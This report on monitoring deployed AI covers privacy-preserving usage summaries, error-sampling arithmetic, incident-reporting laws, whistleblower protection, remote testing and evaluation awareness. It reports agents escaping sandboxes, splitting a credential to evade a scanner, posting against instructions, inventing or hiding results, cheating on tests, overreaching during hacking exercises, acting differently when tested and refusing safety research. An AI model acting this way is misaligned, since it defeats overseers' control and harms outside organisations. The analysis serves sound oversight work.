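A developer can also study how people use a model without having its staff read their conversations. Anthropic introduced a system for this in *Clio* (2024). It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as what the user asked for.
2. Software turns each note into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
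3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary without private details.
4. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "coding" and move down to narrower topics.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such summaries, describes two further protections. The system removes groups with few conversations (for example, fewer than 50), and another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

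One run of the method over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so 10 million would cost about $4,900 at the same rate. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, *Clio* recovered the correct category about 94 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to show that questions about, say, tax fraud have become more common, but much less useful for finding 100 harmful sessions among 10 million, because at the same error rate 600,000 sessions would be put in the wrong group.

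The privacy protections make rare misuse even harder to see. If the system sorted the 100 harmful sessions into five groups of 20, it would delete all five. If it put them in a larger group with similar but harmless requests, the summary would describe the harmless majority.

Large operations would be easier to notice, but perhaps not to recognize as misuse. The dating apps in Anthropic's report sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, enough to form a conspicuous group. However, their instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that the apps presented the personas as real people. An analyst would have needed to see who ran the accounts and how they advertised the service.

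*Urania* (2025) offers stronger protection through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. In its basic form, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any particular output by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designers choose ε. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so if a summary had a 1 per cent chance of mentioning nerve gas without a certain conversation, including that conversation could raise the chance to at most about 2.7 per cent. The guarantee covers dangerous conversations as well as innocent ones, so an overseer can't expect such a summary to expose a single dangerous conversation.

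Summaries are more promising for outsiders who have no access to customer data, such as METR at Anthropic. The summaries could show an evaluator which kinds of use were growing and where the developer's classifiers might need testing. The evaluator would still have to ask someone with access to the transcripts to look for the people responsible for any misuse.

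## Detecting malfunctions from performance data, incident reports and staff disclosures

A classifier can learn to flag a request for help with a dangerous virus because the request itself is suspicious, but a malfunction may begin with an ordinary request. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters, and one letter mistakenly tells a patient to take 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5. The letter reads as smoothly as a correct one, so only someone who knows the right dose, or looks it up, will notice the error.

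A sandbox escape is easier to spot than an ordinary error because the agent leaves commands in its transcript that look wrong even to a reviewer who knows little about the task. To find ordinary errors, an overseer needs to know the right answers, and people may disagree about what those are. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer used the same data to argue that the tool was fair by another measure, because a given score meant the same risk in every group. Likewise, the hospital would have to decide whether leaving a discontinued drug out of a letter is an error before anyone could count such errors.

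### NIST's six categories

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after launch, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the discussions with 87 papers and sorts the work into six categories. The hospital examples below are hypothetical.

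| Category | Question | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Wrong doses become more common |
| Operational | Does it provide consistent service across its infrastructure? | Letters fail to load on one ward |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | Doctors sign letters without reading them |
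| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Someone hides instructions to the model in a referral |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and directives? | The system keeps patient data longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Young doctors never learn to summarise a case |

The categories overlap. A wrong dose is a failure of functionality, but it reaches the patient only if the doctor fails to catch it, which is a matter of human factors. Human factors came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the papers. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Monitoring of human factors is also weakened most when overseers leave the site, since a log may record a doctor's signature but not whether the doctor read the letter.

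Rao and colleagues mainly collect problems rather than solutions. One participant asked how to monitor a system in an air-gapped environment. Others complained that they had no reliable correct answers to compare with a model's output.

### How many answers someone has to check

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists check a random sample of 200 letters a week and find a serious error in 0.5 per cent of them. The supplier then installs a new version of the model, and the true error rate doubles to 1 per cent.

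The pharmacists will not notice this quickly. They would find an average of one error a week at the old rate and two at the new one, and weekly counts vary enough by chance to hide that difference easily. They would find no errors in about 37 per cent of weeks at the old rate and about 13 per cent at the new one.

Let p₁ be the old error rate, p₂ the new one, and n the number of letters they must check in each period, before and after the change. A standard approximation is:

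n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of this size. For the hospital:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84.
- The part in square brackets is 0.004975 + 0.0099 = 0.014875.
- The difference between the rates is 0.005, and its square is 0.000025.
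- 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025 is about 4,700.

Checking 4,700 letters at 200 a week would take the pharmacists more than five months, even if they had already checked another 4,700 before the change. If the hospital sends 2,000 letters a week, about 235 extra letters with serious errors would go out in that time.

Larger changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 2 per cent takes about 860 letters in each period, and detecting a rise from 0.5 to 5 per cent takes about 200, or one week's work. This kind of monitoring is therefore good at catching a badly broken model but can easily miss one that has become slightly worse.

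The pharmacists could test for a change every week instead of waiting, but at the same 5 per cent threshold they would get a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. With a stricter threshold they would get fewer false alarms but take longer to detect real changes.

### Who supplies the right answers

A forward-deployed engineer could go through the doubtful letters with the pharmacists. Without one, the hospital has to do most of this checking itself. At five minutes a letter, checking 200 a week takes about 17 hours of a pharmacist's time. The developer also benefits, so the contract should specify who pays for the work and what the hospital reports.

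The report could contain only the model version, the total number of letters checked and the total number of errors, like the summaries that a customer could send from a closed network.

Software should randomly choose which letters to check, because complaints alone wouldn't show how often errors occur. The hospital might also have two pharmacists independently check some of the same letters. Otherwise, if a stricter pharmacist took over the checks, the model could seem to have got worse when it hadn't.

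Vadlamani and colleagues point out that in real use, correct answers may arrive late or never. An overdose may be discovered when the patient returns, for example, but most patients who receive a slightly wrong dose won't return to the hospital, and those who do may have other illnesses that explain their symptoms.

A second AI model could check all 2,000 letters, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. The pharmacists would still need to check its results on a sample of letters, including some it had marked as correct.

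The hospital can also monitor some signs of trouble without knowing the right answer. For example, software can check every letter and count how often doctors change a dose before signing. But a fall in corrections could mean either that the model has improved or that the doctors have stopped reading the letters.

### Faults that users noticed before the developer

Even a developer that runs its own service can be slow to find a malfunction. In August 2025 three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first bug, on 5 August, sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Users began to complain early that month, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

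On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise in complaints to the change. It deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared.

The first bug's small initial effect helps to explain the delay. If 5 per cent of Sonnet 4's answers were normally bad and every misdirected request also produced a bad one, the bug would at first have raised the rate to about 5.8 per cent. Detecting that rise would take about 12,500 checked answers in each period. In the worst hour the rate would have been about 20 per cent, which roughly 70 checked answers would reveal. Many misdirected requests probably still got good answers, which would have made the early fault even harder to detect.

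Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules, which protect customers, also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. As a result, the engineers lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

One of the other bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, which could have been found without knowing the correct answers. Anthropic has since added an automatic check for unexpected characters.

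Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another round of complaints about its programming tool, in March and April 2026, to three changes in the surrounding software. One change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it also cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

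Anthropic's staff used the tool every day, but neither their use nor the company's tests reproduced the faults at first. Many staff were running a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more staff to use the exact public version. It says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

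Both cases suggest that a developer can do without staff at a customer's site if the customer's users can easily send the developer examples of malfunctions. A model on a closed network usually has no feedback button, or has one that sends reports only to the customer.

### What the law requires companies to report

Once someone finds a serious malfunction, the law may require the company to report it to the authorities. The main rules at the end of 2026 were as follows.

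| Law | Who reports | What they report | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems in listed sensitive uses | Serious incidents | Generally within 15 days, sooner for the gravest | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force |
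| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect in 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, introduced the delay in the first row. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems that lawmakers agreed to postpone. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the regulation also makes the European Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office will receive serious-incident reports for those systems, and the regulation clarifies the office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site.

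The code of practice is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers may comply with the Act in other ways. Companies that sign have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025). Signatories must also look for incidents in the media and in research, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

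act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission also wants companies to keep records continuously, because the signs that precede an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time anyone knows about it.

These deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of the incident or establishes that it happened. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a two-day deadline would not have made it look sooner.

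The laws also set a high threshold for harm. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and points to a materially higher catastrophic risk. The policy researcher Mackenzie Arnold concluded that the Hugging Face break-in would seemingly not have been reportable in California, New York or Illinois, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

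The amended AI Act may also not cover a research model that never leaves the company. As Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces it, the Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU or place systems or general-purpose models on its market. California's SB 53 does cover internal use. It requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office an assessment of the risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. But Transformer reports that one adviser reviews these assessments, that the public can't read them, and that the law sets no minimum standard for what they contain. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not of whether those plans are adequate.

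Under these rules, neither California nor the EU would have learned that a model had gradually become less accurate. The hospital's error rate could double without a reportable incident until a patient was harmed and someone traced the harm to the letter.

### The model that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had no legal duty to withdraw the internal model it described on 20 July 2026. The company had built it to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped when a sandbox blocked them, while this one often looked for a way out.

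In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the messaging service Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

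In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the test's servers. A scanner blocked the command because it contained an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the command ran, so the scanner never read the whole credential. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

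OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that can pause a session. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions because each step may look harmless on its own.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access several weeks before the July announcement, and says it has seen no serious circumvention since.

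This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed some known failures, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the replay used situations the company already understood. OpenAI also assigned the "low severity" rating itself. In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some that belonged to other employees. A security team at another company might have rated that case as more severe.

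Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub submission at least ten weeks after it happened. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a forum post about verification and validation (checking a system against its requirements), points out that OpenAI's published account never mentions its Model Spec. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and it already tells them to put the user's explicit instruction above instructions they find in a task. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI also examined why its earlier tests of this rule missed the problem.

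### METR's 44 incidents and the search for causes

Agents have also misbehaved at companies other than OpenAI. In May 2026 METR published a report on the risks of agents that AI companies use internally, based on models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or gave themselves extra permissions. Others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

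The 44 cases show that the problem affects more than one developer, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many sessions the companies searched or how thoroughly. Readers also can't use the cases to rank the companies, since a company that looks harder and shares more will seem worse.

A list of incidents also doesn't show what caused them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model did this only to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it did so to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs much stronger measures.

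On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigation or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents had deceived people or worked together, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

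Next, the investigators would look for the cause in training. A program could search the training data for similar behaviour, to find out whether the company had accidentally rewarded it. The company could also run a more demanding experiment, called an ablation, in which it trains a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The investigators would then judge whether the company's planned repairs addressed the cause.

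METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The three researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in could not run the main model. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests using a narrower one to publish basic facts sooner.

The proposal still depends on companies agreeing to it. Two commentators quoted by Common Dreams would prefer a federal body, modelled on the US agency that investigates air crashes, that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. That would remove the need for consent, though the body would also have to employ people who can understand the training data it obtains.

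### What staff can reveal, and who protects them

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, refers to media reports that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. Error rates would not reveal such a warning, and a company might leave it out of its incident report.

Employees may also know that a manager switched off a check to meet a deadline, or that the team agreed not to count a certain failure as an incident. Staff at the hospital might know that doctors stopped reading the letters months ago. An overseer who hears this can ask for the settings, the minutes or the record of how long each letter was open. One person's account may be mistaken or biased by a grievance, so it is most useful as a guide to where to look.

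Interviews can also help outsiders judge a company's public account. For its November assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration overall. METR was assessing acceleration, but a company could understate its malfunctions in the same way.

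People speak more freely if the interviewer promises not to name them. In a small team, however, what someone says may be enough to identify them, so the interviewer should look for a document or a second witness before using their account. Confidentiality also has limited value if the company chooses whom the interviewer meets, as OpenAI does.

Employees who go to the authorities need protection from dismissal. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of that law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the company's directors.

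The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected legal violations. A model that has started making more errors in drug doses may be neither a catastrophic risk nor illegal.

SB 53 also lists who may receive the information: the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so an employee who takes a concern to METR can't count on this protection. The dismissals at OpenAI give staff reason to worry about that.

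The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. But a report must still concern a breach, and many malfunctions are not breaches.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act was written mainly for a customer's staff. When a developer withdraws its engineers from a hospital, the pharmacists and doctors become the main witnesses to malfunctions, but SB 53 does not protect them because they don't work for the developer. The hospital could promise in its contract that staff may report faults directly to the developer without asking a manager first.

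### Do voluntary reports miss most incidents?

Critics of voluntary reporting argue that companies disclose only the incidents they can't hide or don't mind admitting. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) illustrates the second complaint. It is an entry in a public database that software compiles from news articles, and it combines several break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The summary mentions actual breaches, but the software's explanation of its classification focuses on potential dangers because the article did. The number of entries in such a database partly depends on what journalists chose to write about.

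Companies also miss their own incidents. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found three in which Claude had reached other organisations' production systems. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, after OpenAI's break-in had become public. Until then, a database that relied on Anthropic's disclosures would have recorded none of them, and a legal duty to report known incidents would not have helped while Anthropic was unaware of them.

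So the critics are right that the counts are too low, and a rising count is also hard to interpret. If a company reports 10 incidents one year and 30 the next, its models may have become worse, or the company may have started looking for incidents properly.

An overseer can estimate how many incidents a company has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose the company's log contains 40 incidents. Outside reviewers search the same transcripts with their own methods and find 20, of which 8, or 40 per cent, are in the log. If the log contains the same share of all incidents, the total is about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100, so the company has missed roughly 60.

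This assumes that the two searches are independent. In practice, both will tend to find the most obvious incidents, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Reviewers can reduce this problem by reading a random sample of transcripts and by asking staff which failures they remember. If an employee describes an incident that appears on neither list, the reviewers can look up its transcript and find out why both searches missed it.

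## Testing a running model from a distance

An overseer who can still query the running model can look for faults before users encounter them. The hospital's pharmacists, for example, could invent 500 patient files, decide the correct doses beforehand, and have the model draft a discharge letter for each patient. Software could then check the doses, so nobody would have to read 500 letters.

This kind of oversight needs only a connection and an account, so it can continue after the developer's engineers have left.

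### Repeating a fixed set of tests

The simplest method is to send the model the same tasks every month, with the same settings and scoring, and compare the failure rates. Because the tasks don't change, the overseer can also see which ones the model used to pass and now fails. A fault therefore tends to show up after fewer checks than if the overseer reviewed a fresh sample each week.

A shared test set also allows comparisons between models. The security company Gray Swan tests AI agents in 25 scenarios where they have a chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1 per cent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at 0.8 per cent,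 an agent that had 100 such chances a day would cheat five or six times a week.

These comparisons are fair only if the setup around the model stays the same. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent. An overseer who raised the budget between June and December might mistake the effect of the larger budget for an improvement in the model.

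Someone also has to check how the model got its score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

A fixed set of test tasks misses any fault that the tasks don't touch. It also becomes less useful over time, because later models may learn the answers in training once they are online. Private tasks stay useful longer, but an overseer who sends them through the developer's own service may leave a copy in the developer's logs.

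### Using ordinary-looking accounts

An overseer can also sign up like any other customer and send everyday requests. The developer then can't give the tester special treatment, and the tester sees what the public gets, with all the filters and hidden instructions in place. Someone testing Claude this way in August 2025 might have spotted the Thai characters in its English replies.

Such an account shows much less about what the model could do without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that filters can hide a model's abilities, and that limits on the number of requests may prevent a tester from collecting enough results. An account used to test misuse protections also looks like a misuser's, so the developer may ban it. The overseer could tell one senior person at the developer about the account, but not the staff who review flags. The test would also show how quickly those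 staff react.

On a customer's closed network, only the customer can create the account.

### Replaying real tasks

Invented tasks may differ from what users really ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI makes tests from real use. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a predicted rate for each kind. OpenAI used the method to forecast how models would behave after release, but an overseer could also use it on a running model by replaying last month's tasks after every update.

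The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. In the categories where OpenAI could compare the replay with its usual set of difficult prompts, the replay was right 92 per cent of the time, and predictions from the prompts were right 54 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the rates predicted by the replay were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

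The replay's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real service.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world. An overseer can't let a test copy send real emails or delete real files, so another model has to imitate the responses the agent would get. In a test on OpenAI's internal programming sessions, a judge model compared real and imitated sessions and picked the imitation as the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing, once the imitating model had access to material that an outsider would rarely have, including the original session,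 the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool use.

Outsiders can replay public conversations. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64 per cent of comparisons. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough to base a decision on one comparison.

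Replay can only test the kinds of request that people already make. It also stops after one reply, so it may miss problems that develop as the user responds.

### Letting AI systems write the tests

An overseer can use AI models to test an agent in situations that no user has created. The overseer gives an "auditor" model a goal, such as finding out whether the agent hides its mistakes. The auditor makes up a company and a task, plays the part of the user and the tools, and changes its approach depending on what the agent does. Another model scores the transcripts, so the overseer gets a large set of results with very little human work.

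The results depend heavily on how the auditor sets up the situation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes research with Gram, an auditing system for Google's Gemini agents. When the researchers made the environments more realistic and nudged the agents less towards misbehaviour, the measured rate of sabotage fell almost to zero. Perhaps the earlier tests had provoked behaviour that would rarely occur in practice. But a gentler test may also miss the rare situations in which an agent would commit sabotage.

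AI auditors can misread transcripts, as the Hugging Face investigators found, so people still need to check a sample. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* raises the more serious concern that a misaligned model could sabotage its own tests if it helps to debug the systems that test it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex have both done this kind of debugging. An overseer can reduce this risk by using another company's model as the auditor.

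### Access levels AL1 to AL3

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators, each including everything in the level before it. These differ from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which rate a whole audit.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a clean result can support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including to versions with fewer safeguards; the chain of thought; basic information; at least 20 working days | "We found no obvious weaknesses." Suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model |
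| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; the filters' responses; details of the developer's settings and test methods | "We tried hard to bring out this ability, or to break this safeguard, and failed." Suitable for a model with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box access; a breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | "We also looked inside the model for abilities it might be hiding." Suitable when a decision to deploy depends on the result |

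None of the levels includes records of how people use the model, so even an AL3 evaluation can't support a claim about how often a deployed model is misused.

Charnock and colleagues think the leading developers could already offer AL2, and that outsiders had not yet tried AL3 on any closed model. Evaluators have often had less than even AL1 access. For example, they had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. The levels were designed mainly for tests before release, but the EU code of practice also covers monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring companies that sign it to give outside monitors the chain of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

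### How little a clean result proves

The formula for reading sessions at random also works for tests. If a model fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

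An evaluator who sees no failures in n tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is 1 in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean tests.

The real upper limit on the failure rate is often higher. If the grading software detects only half of the failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with up to 2,000 failures per million uses. The tests may also not be independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 patient files and makes 100 slightly different versions of each. If the versions of a file tend to pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the limit rises to nearly 10 per cent.

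Most importantly, the rule applies only to uses that resemble the tests. If the invented patient files are all tidy and the hospital's real ones contain contradictory notes from three departments, 3,000 tests without a failure are very weak evidence about the real letters.

Replaying real tasks makes a test more like actual use, but it doesn't help evaluators catch rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million; the chance is about 10 per cent. They suggest replaying more of the risky conversations, then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for the oversampling. This works only if the evaluator knows which conversations are risky.

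### Recent outside tests

Tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't, because one success may be enough. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

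The test shows that the ability exists, but not what an ordinary user could do to a well-guarded company, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Proving that a model lacks the ability would cost far more. At the same cost per run, 3,000 failed attempts would cost about $500,000, and the evaluator still couldn't rule out a success rate of one in 1,000.

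Repeated testing can also measure progress in safeguards. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around one generation of safeguards and several hours for a later one, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

Other tests have produced reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs that four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but some models often refused the work, and researchers cannot tell from a refusal whether a model would have sabotaged the task.

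Remote tests carry their own risks. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) states that AISI could resume most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran.

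### Models that recognise tests

A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. The evaluator would then be measuring how the model behaves when it detects a test, and the 3/n rule would apply only to that behaviour.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

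OpenAI's tests were even easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, recognised at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests and mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, often gave the tests away. Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones, which is the best reason to use them.

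Both studies asked the models directly. They measure whether a model can recognise a test, and a model might never think about it unprompted.

Newer models evidently do consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal computations to examine whether it also acted on this awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum writer cheema reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits of the model, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic didn't publish whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

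The research on this is mixed:

- **Robots.** *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. That might be because the suspicious-looking tasks were different. In one run, the model noted that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, and then did the unsafe thing anyway.
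- **Edited reasoning.** Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing its thoughts about tests raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.
- **Open models.** *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

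The o3 editing experiment is the strongest of these because the researchers changed only the reasoning. If other models react the same way, a test could understate covert misbehaviour by nearly half.

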